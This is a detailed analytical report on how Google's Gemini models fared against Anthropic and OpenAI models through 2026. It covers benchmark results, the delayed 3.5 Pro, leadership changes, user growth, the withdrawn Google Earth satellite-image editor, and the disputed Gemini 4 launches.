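Mollick had a different explanation for the disappointment. In a guide published on One Useful Thing in February 2026, shortly before 3.1 Pro came out, he wrote that the top models had become so close that the app and harness now mattered more for most people. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead in those areas. He gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a similar request. ChatGPT and Claude returned working spreadsheets and PowerPoint files with citations he could follow up. Gemini's website couldn't produce either kind of file and gave no citations. He called the site "much less capable", though he considered the model "just as good".

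His own experience supports him. In November, Gemini 3 cleaned his data and wrote a 14-page paper while working in a harness that could open files and run code. Three months later, the ordinary website could not produce a spreadsheet for him. Since the benchmarks mostly bypass the website, a model could lead them while website users saw little benefit.

This explanation doesn't account for the GDPval-AA results, though. Every model in that test works in the same harness, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro still did worse than their closest competitors. Cortesi's complaints also came from a harness with plenty of tools. The website explains the missing files and citations, but the models themselves also seem to have been less dependable over many steps, at least in some kinds of work. This may be because Anthropic and OpenAI had been training their models heavily for coding agents.

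Mollick expected Google to catch up soon. By April he had become less patient, if gentic.news' *Google Gemini's UI Harness Lags Behind Claude, GPT, Analyst Says* (2026) quotes him correctly. The AI-written article reports that he called 3.1 Pro a "very good model" that could make Office documents but whose app did not let it do so, and that he said the gap with Claude and ChatGPT "has only been growing".

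One of Mollick's readers replied to his February guide that he had undersold Google's other tools. The reader prepared podcast interviews by loading a guest's book and past interviews into NotebookLM, Google's program for working with collections of documents, and then attaching the collection to Gemini, which could compare it with recent statements on the web. Mollick himself recommended NotebookLM and considered Google's image generator the best available. People who mainly wanted these tools had good reason to prefer Gemini, but the Intelligence Index, which then tested only text, covered neither of them. On MMMU-Pro, a separate test of reasoning about images, Google's models held the top three places in February.

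Some of Gemini's firmest defenders used its models through other software, not the Gemini app. Thorsten Ball, a programmer who works on the coding agent Amp, reported in *Joy and Curiosity 63* that his team had switched Amp to Gemini 3 Pro, "the best model I've used as an agent so far", though he knew that others felt differently. The novelist Robin Sloan builds Gemini models into his own programs. In *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini*, Sloan (2026) says he prefers them for their speed, price and versatility, especially with images, and argues that Google was still developing a general model while its rivals concentrated on coding. His one complaint was that Google was withdrawing Gemini 3 Pro less than four months after its release.

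## May to September 2026: Google has no new flagship and opinion turns

At its annual developer conference on 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and promised the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. Google missed that date and instead released three more Flash models, on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 around the end of August, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had topped the Intelligence Index in February, remained Google's newest Pro model all summer.

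### What a Flash model is for

Flash models give up some ability for speed and a low price. This suits developers whose programs send thousands of requests a day and Google itself, which has to answer an enormous number of searches. Flash models are also easier to improve. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites people who told The Wall Street Journal that changing a Flash model takes less computing power than changing a Pro model, so several teams can try different ideas at once.

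Gemini 3.5 Flash was meant to be a cheap model, but it cost three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, at $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $9 per million written. Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* notes that this was getting close to the $2 and $12 that Google charged for 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts the cost of running the whole index at $1,552, 75% more than for 3.1 Pro, because the new model read far more text during long tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55 points on the index, two fewer than 3.1 Pro had in February.

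Gemini 3.5 Flash was very fast, though, and much better at office work, where Gemini had been weak. On GDPval-AA, which tests such work, it scored 1,656, compared with 1,314 for 3.1 Pro and 1,674 for GPT-5.4. It cost roughly a third as much as Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4.7 (Buntz, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scores within two points of Anthropic's flagship*). In May, Google still looked competitive, provided that 3.5 Pro arrived soon.

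### Why 3.5 Pro did not arrive

Google said little about the delay. A spokesperson told Reuters in July that the company was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Google was struggling to fix the model's coding. Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues* adds that Google had changed the training data in late June, but that the results disappointed its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

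Analysts pressed Pichai about this on the earnings call of 22 July. He insisted that Google was still at the frontier in many respects but admitted that it needed to improve at "coding and agentic coding" (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, Reuters). He spent one short sentence on 3.5 Pro and moved on to Gemini 4, which Google had begun to train (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). He also said that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models" (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*, 2026). A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer turns it into an assistant.

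These accounts fit together quite well. If the base model behind 3.5 Pro was too small, extra training in coding might have brought Flash and Pro to nearly the same level, and few customers would have paid more for Pro. Google has not confirmed this. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites Google DeepMind engineers who pointed to an earlier cause. One of them said that in summer 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals were getting ahead on coding and agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was doing very well in LMArena's votes at the time, which may have made the problem easy to miss.

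Nolan counts three missed deadlines by August. In early September Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon", and the next large model Google released was a Gemini 4 model.

### The change of leadership

On 5 August Alphabet announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over day-to-day management and now reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two other well-known engineers left to start a company called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini with Noam Shazeer, who had gone to OpenAI in June, so the project lost all three of its leaders in about two months. Cai reported for Reuters, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, that Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news.

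Many outsiders took this as a verdict on Gemini. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google had to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about other lines of research. Hassabis gave a different reason, saying that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, was close enough to need his full attention. A Google spokesperson said his move and Dean's departure were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google also invested in Discovery Loop, which suggests it parted from the founders on decent terms.

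3.5 Pro was already late when Dean and Vinyals left, so the departures probably did not cause the delay. The delay may well have contributed to the wider departures, however. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind, but also because rivals paid well and might soon go public. Reuters' source expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini more towards products, and said leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed his appointment.

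### More weight on agents

Google's ranking fell partly because Artificial Analysis changed what it measured. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index, which added harder tests of agentic tasks and dropped an instruction-following test that the best models had nearly mastered. GDPval-AA and a test of using tools in banking now made up 34% of the score, compared with 25% for agent tests previously. Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, made up another 16%. A rotating panel of leading models now judged GDPval-AA, which Gemini 3 Pro had once judged.

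Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 57 points to 46, while the smaller 3.5 Flash dropped only from 55 to 50 and overtook it. Neither model had changed, so someone who mainly asks Gemini questions had no reason to think it had got worse. In May, 3.1 Pro had been level with Claude Opus 4.7, but a month later it was ten points behind the newer Opus 4.8. Some of that gap comes from improvements to Opus, but the new scoring weights evidently exposed the weakness at long tasks that users had complained about in February.

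### How far behind Google was

These are scores on version 4.1, with the average time and cost per task in the index. Each is from the month shown, and the prices of 3.7 and 3.8 Flash include a temporary discount.

| Model | Measured | Index | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 60 | not given | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 56 | 6.4 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 55 | 3.7 | $0.99 |
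| Gemini 3.5 Flash | July | 50 | 2.7 | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | 50 | 1.3 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | 56 | 1.7 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 59 | 2.5 | $0.58 |

By overall score, Google was about three months behind in September, since 3.8 Flash was one point short of what Fable 5 had scored in June. The real gap may have been slightly larger, because Fable 5's score might have risen after June. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives 3.6 Flash 50 points, but by August the company was giving the same model 52. Shao reports that 3.8 Flash was in tenth place, which was poor for Google's best model but respectable for one designed to be cheap.

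Google was ahead of most competitors on speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), 3.7 Flash wrote about 340 tokens per second, nearly three times as many as GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that scored one point higher on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash, its fourth Flash model* (2026) called 3.8 Flash the cheapest model at its level, but Google was charging half its standard price until the end of the year. At full price, a task would cost about $1.16, more than GPT-5.5 cost in June.

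Google's results on coding changed quickly. In August Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. A few weeks later Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of its runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can make a working change to existing software, as did Claude Opus 5. The average cost per task was $2.36 for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus, and many programmers would have been happy with that result at a fifth of the price. Opus 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so this does not show that Google had caught up with Fable 5.1.

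Gemini remained further behind at long office tasks. 3.7 Flash had a rating of 1,525 on GDPval-AA in August, while Fable 5 had 1,818 in June. By the usual formula, judges would prefer Fable's work about five times in six. Both models rated well above human professionals, whose rating the test's makers set at 1,000. On a different test, made up of complicated questions about spreadsheets and documents, 3.7 Flash came first with 60%, ahead of Opus 5 with 54% and Fable 5 with 49%.

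Google's own comparisons left out the flagship models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These are sensible rivals for a Flash model, but comparing it with them did not answer the question investors were asking.

### Private tests and seventh place

On 4 September, two days after Google released 3.8 Flash, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again. Version 4.2 doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, which makes tuning to the test harder. One new test, AA-Briefcase, consists of projects that would take people weeks and involve reading thousands of files. Another requires answers from long professional documents and gives no credit unless every detail is right. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, because the best models had almost mastered it.

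Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second. Google was seventh among the companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.AI. Z.AI's place above Google is surprising, because in August its GLM-5.2 had 53 points on version 4.1, six fewer than Google's 3.8 Flash later scored. Unless Z.AI released a better model in between, the new tests put it ahead of Google.

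Google also lost its claim to the best value. Before the change, no model had been both cheaper and better than 3.8 Flash. Afterwards, Artificial Analysis listed only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI as having models that no other model beat on both price and quality. The new tests and the arrival of GPT-6 Astra may both have contributed. The new results mean that the 59 points exaggerated how close Flash was to the leaders on long projects. They don't prove that Google had tuned Flash to the old tests, because long projects are also harder.

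Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57 at its medium setting in early September. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)*, which uses a later version of the index, lists its score as 30.

### Impatient users and a billion of them

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote "gemini who?" on X when a Meta model overtook all of Google's in early September. He had made the same joke in July, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Wang was promoting a competitor, but some of Gemini's fans were almost as harsh. TechRadar's *'I also want to feel the frontier'* takes its title from a Reddit thread in which users envied people with Fable 5.1 and Astra. One thought Google no longer had enough talent and was saving its computing power for other products. Others joked that Google would cancel its next Pro model and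 release another Flash.

They wanted a model that Google had not released, whereas the complaints about Gemini 3 Pro had concerned invented facts and botched edits. Google had not cancelled anything. Several people in the same threads defended 3.8 Flash as excellent for its price, or wanted to stay for NotebookLM and the connection with Android. A journalist's selection of Reddit posts can't show which view was more common.

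Meanwhile, the number of people using the Gemini app kept growing:

| Date | Monthly users |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million |
| March 2025 | 350 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| February 2026 | over 750 million |
| May 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |

The first two figures became public through court documents, according to 9to5Google (2025), and the others come from Google. In October 2026 Alphabet again said "1B+", according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

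The Gemini app grew faster as Google fell behind than it had while Gemini 3 was winning praise. It gained about 30 million users a month between October and February, and about 40 million a month from February to August. This is partly because Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search, and was replacing the older Google Assistant with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Google has not explained what counts as a monthly active user. Someone who opens the app once by accident might count. Google also doesn't publish how many people pay for Gemini.

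Other figures are harder to attribute to defaults. The research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. People have to type or speak a prompt, so these figures are better evidence that they find Gemini useful. However, Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel.

Developers can switch models fairly easily, and their use of Gemini grew too, from 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter to nearly 32 billion in the third. Some of that growth may come from longer answers, since 3.8 Flash writes 30% more tokens per task than 3.7 Flash. Together these figures make it hard to believe that Gemini was useless to most people. They can't show whether it was better or worse than Claude or ChatGPT, because few people compare all three before using the one on their phone.

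### A day of invented satellite pictures

Google's habit of adding Gemini to familiar products caused a different kind of trouble on 30 July. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) announced that Google Earth's web users could zoom in on a place, press "create image" and describe what they wanted to see. The image model Nano Banana 2 would then alter the satellite or aerial view. Horowitz suggested restoring Pompeii or putting a cabin beside a lake.

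Researchers who use satellite pictures to check the news immediately asked the tool for more troubling scenes. Henk van Ess requested refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool had not refused any of his requests. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the pictures NPR made of a flooded US Capitol and fires on Iran's Kharg Island. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) shows a false Russian missile silo that an analyst at the federation placed next to a real one.

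Google first replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that people could check with Gemini or Google Lens. The tests had already contradicted the claim about blocking harmful topics. The watermark helps an investigator who suspects a fake, but most people who see a shocking picture on social media won't check it. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar objection in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026).

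On 31 July Google withdrew its satellite image editor while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said the false pictures had never appeared on the map that other users see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). That is an important limit on the harm, and people could already make such fakes with separate tools. But Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat expected more fakes if making one took a single click, and he feared that governments would find it easier to dismiss real pictures as fake.

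These pictures showed what users had asked for, unlike the historically inaccurate ones of 2024. But as in 2024, Google would have found the problem if it had tested a few obvious requests before the launch.

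## September to December 2026: Gemini 4 and the dispute over whether Google has caught up

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first model above the Flash class since February, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". On the same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees doubted the model because it did better on benchmarks than in their own work. Bloomberg also reported that Google had given up on Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June.

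### The jump from Gemini 3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same as GPT-6 Astra. That put Google back among the top three companies, less than four weeks after it ranked seventh. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* ranks the model eighth among 223 comparable models, so Anthropic and OpenAI evidently had several entries above it.

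Argon improved most at agentic tasks, where Gemini had been weak. It passed 57% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 53 points more than 3.1 Pro. It also came first, with 78%, on AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business programs.

Google attributed Argon's unusually large gain to more computing power and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The computing explanation fits Pichai's statement to investors in July that the next generation would need much larger base models. One of Bloomberg's sources also called Gemini 4 very large. The organisational explanation is vaguer. Google had begun training Gemini 4 before Kavukcuoglu took over in August, so the change of leadership explains at most part of the gain.

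### Announced first, on sale later

Google released both of its large Gemini 4 models in two steps. At first only approved cybersecurity partners could use Argon, through the Fairwind Program. On 13 October Google opened it to developers through the API and to paying users of its consumer products. Carbon went through the same steps on 28 October and 10 November. A model that is good at finding security holes is also useful to attackers, which is a good reason to let defenders have it first. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Google wanted to gather feedback and improve the safeguards before the wider release.

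Because of the delay, people argued about each model before most of them could try it. Alex Januschewsky, who writes about AI for small Austrian businesses, complained on 29 October that Argon had still not appeared in his Google Workspace account. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Januschewsky (2026) called the new model an impressive table but not yet a tool. Even after the general release, app users could only use Carbon with an AI Ultra subscription, which costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the United States.

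Google charged developers $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for either model, and had scheduled both prices to double on 1 December. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, at the introductory rate, Carbon cost a quarter as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it generates many tokens. In Artificial Analysis' September tests, Argon generated 62,000 tokens per task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon cost less, at $1.99 per task compared with $3.26, but only because of a discount; at full price it would have cost $3.98. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point less than either and cost a little over a third of Argon's discounted price.

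### Nineteen rows

Google published a table of 19 benchmarks when it opened Argon to the public. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit run by AI, counts 13 rows in which Argon is first, one tie and five in which it is behind. The judge in the audit was a Claude model, made by one of Google's competitors, but the count holds up. Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) finds Argon at the top of 14 rows, which is the same result if the tie counts as a first place. These are some of the rows, in per cent:

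| Test | Argon | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (professional work) | 68.9 | 67.0 |
| Harvey's test of legal work | 19.6 | 6.7 |
| GraphWalks (very long texts) | 84.2 | 71.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DeepSWE (changes to software) | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Vibe Code Bench (coding) | 91.9 | 90.3 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 55.0 | 65.5 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 57.4 | 66.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
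| Terminal-Bench Science | 57.6 | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Argon is weaker at coding than its number of first places suggests. It won two of the four coding tests narrowly and lost the other two by about ten points. Its average over the four was 70.6%, behind Opus 5.5 with 73.3% and Astra with 71.9%. Its leads on legal work and very long texts are too large to dismiss, although its winning score on the legal test is still low.

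The results of such a table depend first on which models it includes. Google compared Argon with Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is fairer than its summer tables, where the flagships were missing. But it left out Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet is smaller than Opus, yet it scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' September tests, the highest of any model. Adding rivals to the table can reduce the number of rows in which Argon comes first, but can't increase it.

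The maker also has to choose which of a rival's scores to print. According to Vellum, a software company, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a DeepSWE score of 67.4% for Fable 5.1, which made Astra's lead look bigger than the wider set of results did. Google explained its own practice in February, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*. It took most rivals' scores from the companies that made the models, preferred scores from the models' highest thinking setting, and ran the tests itself where it found no published score. Google also ran the tests for ten of Argon's 19 scores in the October table.

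Using a rival's highest setting raises its score but also makes it look expensive, because the last point or two can take a great deal of extra thinking. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed that Opus 5.5 at its "high" setting, which costs less than the maximum, scored 54 on the Intelligence Index for about $1.82 a task, while Argon scored 53 for $1.99. Anybody who had seen only Opus's maximum setting would have concluded that Argon was the cheaper way to get about the same result.

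The harness, the software a model runs in during a test, can matter as much as the setting. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 beats Argon by nine points in Google's own table, but Artificial Analysis measured a gap of only three, 60% to 57%. Argon's score is nearly the same in both, so most of the difference comes from Opus, which scored 66.4% in Google's table, probably because it ran in software better suited to it.

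Some of the narrow wins may be luck. The version of DeepSWE that OpenAI reported has 113 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.9 points. If Google used the same version, Argon leads by about four tasks. Google may not have done anything to favour its model here, and if it did, it did much less than in 2023, when its choice of procedure decided whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 came first on MMLU.

The Vals Index is the best check on the table because an outside company, Vals AI, runs it. Argon ranks first on it with 68.90%. The Stochastic Parrot names Sonnet 5.5 as the runner-up with 67.04%, while Actu Alt Plus gives 67.0% to Opus 5.5. Either the two Claude models are nearly tied or one account has the wrong name. Argon leads by 1.9 points in both accounts, so Google's claim to first place was accurate. However, Google did not show readers how close Sonnet was.

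### Carbon's one-point lead

Carbon came first in 15 of the 17 rows in Google's launch table. Franzen found OpenAI ahead on one software engineering test and Anthropic ahead on one test of using a computer. The results from outside Google on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index drew more attention. Carbon scored 59 points, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon scored 50.

Version 5.0 was one day old. For the first time, most of the index came from private material. Artificial Analysis now uses nine tests:

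| Area | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Complete parts of long projects with thousands of files |
| Office work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out jobs in simulated business apps without breaking any rules |
| Office work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer from long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept |
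| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Finish technical jobs on a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out steps of real research |
| Science | CritPt, hard part | 10% | Solve 40 difficult physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions, or decline |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer questions from a corrected Humanity's Last Exam |

Argon had been level with Astra on the old index in September, but on the new version it was seven points behind. Part of the reason is probably Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test with a large weight, on which Google's own table already showed Astra well ahead. Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests: GDPval-AA, one of science programming, and one of reasoning about long documents, and Argon had done very well with long texts.

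Carbon came first in four of the nine tests: HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA. It did not lead in coding or in AA-Briefcase, where Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro all did better, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A lead of one point is too small to show that Carbon was better than Opus 5.5. The published scores are whole numbers, so the real lead could be between almost zero and almost two points. A model could also gain a full point on the index by solving four more of the 40 physics problems or about five more of the 70 science tasks.

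Chance can easily produce differences of that size. Suppose each of the nine scores typically moves by two percentage points when Artificial Analysis reruns the tests. With the weights in the table, the index would move by about 0.7 points and the gap between two models by about 1.0, which is as large as Carbon's lead. Artificial Analysis put the error of an earlier version of the index at about 1%, and errors of that size in both scores could also reverse the order. The top three models were effectively level. The nine-point gap between Carbon and Argon is too large to be chance, and the improvement in two weeks on sale was real.

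Other kinds of outside tests produced similar results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Carbon just behind Opus 5.5 on its new GDPx benchmark, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. In Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents, Carbon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity harness, and Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Claude Code. That is a strong result for Google, whose models had lagged on such tests in August.

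### Which model hallucinates least?

News reports disagreed about how often Carbon makes things up. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called it "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline, while Franzen reported that it hallucinated more than Argon. Franzen was right, since Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11%, the second lowest of any model, and Argon's was 4%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

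A change in the test may have caused some of the confusion. In September Artificial Analysis had given Argon a hallucination rate of 15%. It then removed questions that had become too easy, fixed ambiguous ones and added new ones. Argon's rate on the revised test was 4%. Anyone who compared Carbon's 11% with Argon's old 15% would have thought that Google had reduced hallucination, when the rate had actually risen.

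The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right, so the table shows the average results for every 100 questions asked. The row for Opus 5.5 is calculated from its overall result on the test and its hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 |

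Carbon gets ten more questions right than Argon and about three more wrong, a trade-off most people would accept. Opus scores higher on knowledge than either but guesses much more often. This almost exactly reverses the position of late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led on knowledge and rarely declined to answer. Google had evidently worked on the fault users complained about most, at least in the form this test measures.

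Carbon's restraint also put it first on the Intelligence Index. Avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the total, and Carbon earned about two points more there than Opus 5.5 or Astra. Without that component, Opus would have led. Whether this makes Carbon's first place less deserved depends on the reader. Somebody who checks every answer may prefer a model that gets more answers right, but for most people a confident wrong answer is worse than none, so an index that ignored hallucination would be a poor guide.

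### The charge of tuning to the test

The dispute began with complaints from Bloomberg's sources, which 鲍 summarises in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. Staff who had used Gemini 4 found that it struggled with some programming, and one singled out the design of the parts of a website or app that users see. Two people familiar with the model thought it suffered from benchmaxxing. Edwin Chen, the founder of the data company Surge AI, compared the problem to a parent boasting about a child's score on the SAT, the American university entrance test, when nobody can tell from the score how the child will do in the real world.

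Google called the claim of poor coding inaccurate and pointed to Kavukcuoglu's remark a week earlier, before the complaints were published, that Google was definitely at the frontier. A Google employee who knew the model's development addressed the complaints more directly, telling Bloomberg that people inside the company broadly agreed Gemini 4 was a frontier model and denying that it had trouble with messy, real-world code. Other employees expected it to trail Fable and Astra in some areas even at its best, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026).

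The complaint about design is believable even if the model wasn't tuned to the test. Most coding benchmarks run a program and check whether it works, so a model can pass while producing something ugly. AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately from its fixed criteria. In September Argon met 65% of those criteria, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but its rating was 1,308 for presentation, compared with 1,576 for the quality of its analysis. So Argon did well on the checklist but presented its work badly, much as the employee described. Four weeks later Carbon's presentation rating was 293 points higher than Argon's. If this was the employees' main objection, Google seems to have dealt with a good part of it.

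Chen's comparison applies to every company that advertises its scores. It is also less damaging to Google than it sounds, because it would be odd to dismiss Argon's lead on Surge AI's own benchmark as an empty exam result too. On that benchmark, which tests how well models read specialised charts, Argon scored 71.6%, Astra 71% and Opus 5.5 66.3%.

Opinion online was mostly sceptical. *Gemini 4 Argon Review (2026)* (2026), from GYIBB, a site that gathers users' comments, counted 25% of 77 comments as positive and 35% as negative. One commenter described Google's models as good at benchmarks but "kinda slop in practice". But GYIBB counted the comments on 4 October, nine days before the general release, so hardly any of the commenters can have used Argon. They were mainly judging it by the reputation of earlier Geminis, which was partly deserved but isn't evidence about the new model.

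At the end of November an anonymous poster who claimed to be a former Google DeepMind engineer made the far more serious charge that Google had obtained Gemini 4's scores with versions it never released. 凤凰网's *网传谷歌Gemini 4基准团队11人同日被解雇，举报工程师称基准分数系“热交换”伪造* (2026) reported the allegation, to which Google had not replied. The allegation is unconfirmed and deserves very little weight. Even if true, it would not change the results that customers got from the models they could buy.

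The best of those results come from a programmer who writes as paddo. paddo (2026), in *Two Hours of Carbon*, took six changes that his team had already made to its own software, asked each model to make them again, and graded the results with the tests that came with the original changes. Google could not have tuned its models to this private code. Each model had 20 runs, and a run succeeded only if the new code passed all the tests:

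| Model | Successes | Tokens written | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17 | 1.82 million | $60.38 | $3.55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 1.37 million | $57.68 | $3.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 0.49 million | $38.45 | $2.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 0.45 million | $60.14 | $4.63 |

Four more successes out of 20 could be luck, especially with only six different changes, and paddo would accept calling Carbon and Argon a tie. He also ran the two in different harnesses. Still, if Gemini 4 were good at benchmarks but poor at real code, both versions should have done worse than the Claude models here, and neither did. The test covers only one codebase and one programmer, but it is better evidence than the comments.

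### Half an hour for a fix

Once people could use Carbon, they complained more about its slowness than about wrong answers. It averaged 30 minutes on each of paddo's changes, and Artificial Analysis measured 26 minutes per task, twice the median. When paddo ran four sessions at once on the $99.99 plan, he used up his allowance in about two hours, and four runs stopped in the middle of a fix.

The software company Kernel noticed the same thing in its private tests. *Why is Gemini 4 Carbon taking so long?* (Kernel, 2026) describes Carbon spending close to an hour on bugs that Opus and Astra fixed in minutes. It quotes Theo, a programmer with a large following, who timed Carbon at 22 minutes on its low setting and Opus 5.5 at under ten minutes on its high setting. He called Carbon "unacceptably slow in real world usage". The article also quotes two people who were frustrated because they liked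 the model. Elliot Arledge said he loved it but was losing his mind waiting. Simon Mahns found it so slow that it was nearly unusable, but also thought people were badly underrating it.

The slowness is partly deliberate. Google's launch post said that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon to explore, reason and check its own work, and the extra checking may be why it scores so well. A benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize the time this takes, but a programmer has to sit through it, so the high score and the angry reviews can both be fair. The wait hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, and Google said its own teams had seen Carbon work for days.

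The claim that Gemini 4 offers equal quality for less money is only partly true. On version 5.0 of the index, at full price, Carbon cost $7.76 per task, less than Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting ($10.04) but more than Astra ($6.25). In paddo's tests, Carbon cost less per successful run than Fable 5.2 but more than Opus. At the December price, it would be the most expensive of the three, at about $7.10.

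Companies let subscribers use far more than their fee would buy at API prices. Kernel assumed that a fully used $200 plan gives Opus usage worth about 40 times its price, compared with 13 times for Astra and only three times for Carbon. If that is roughly right, Carbon was a poor bargain for the heavy users who would gain most from it.

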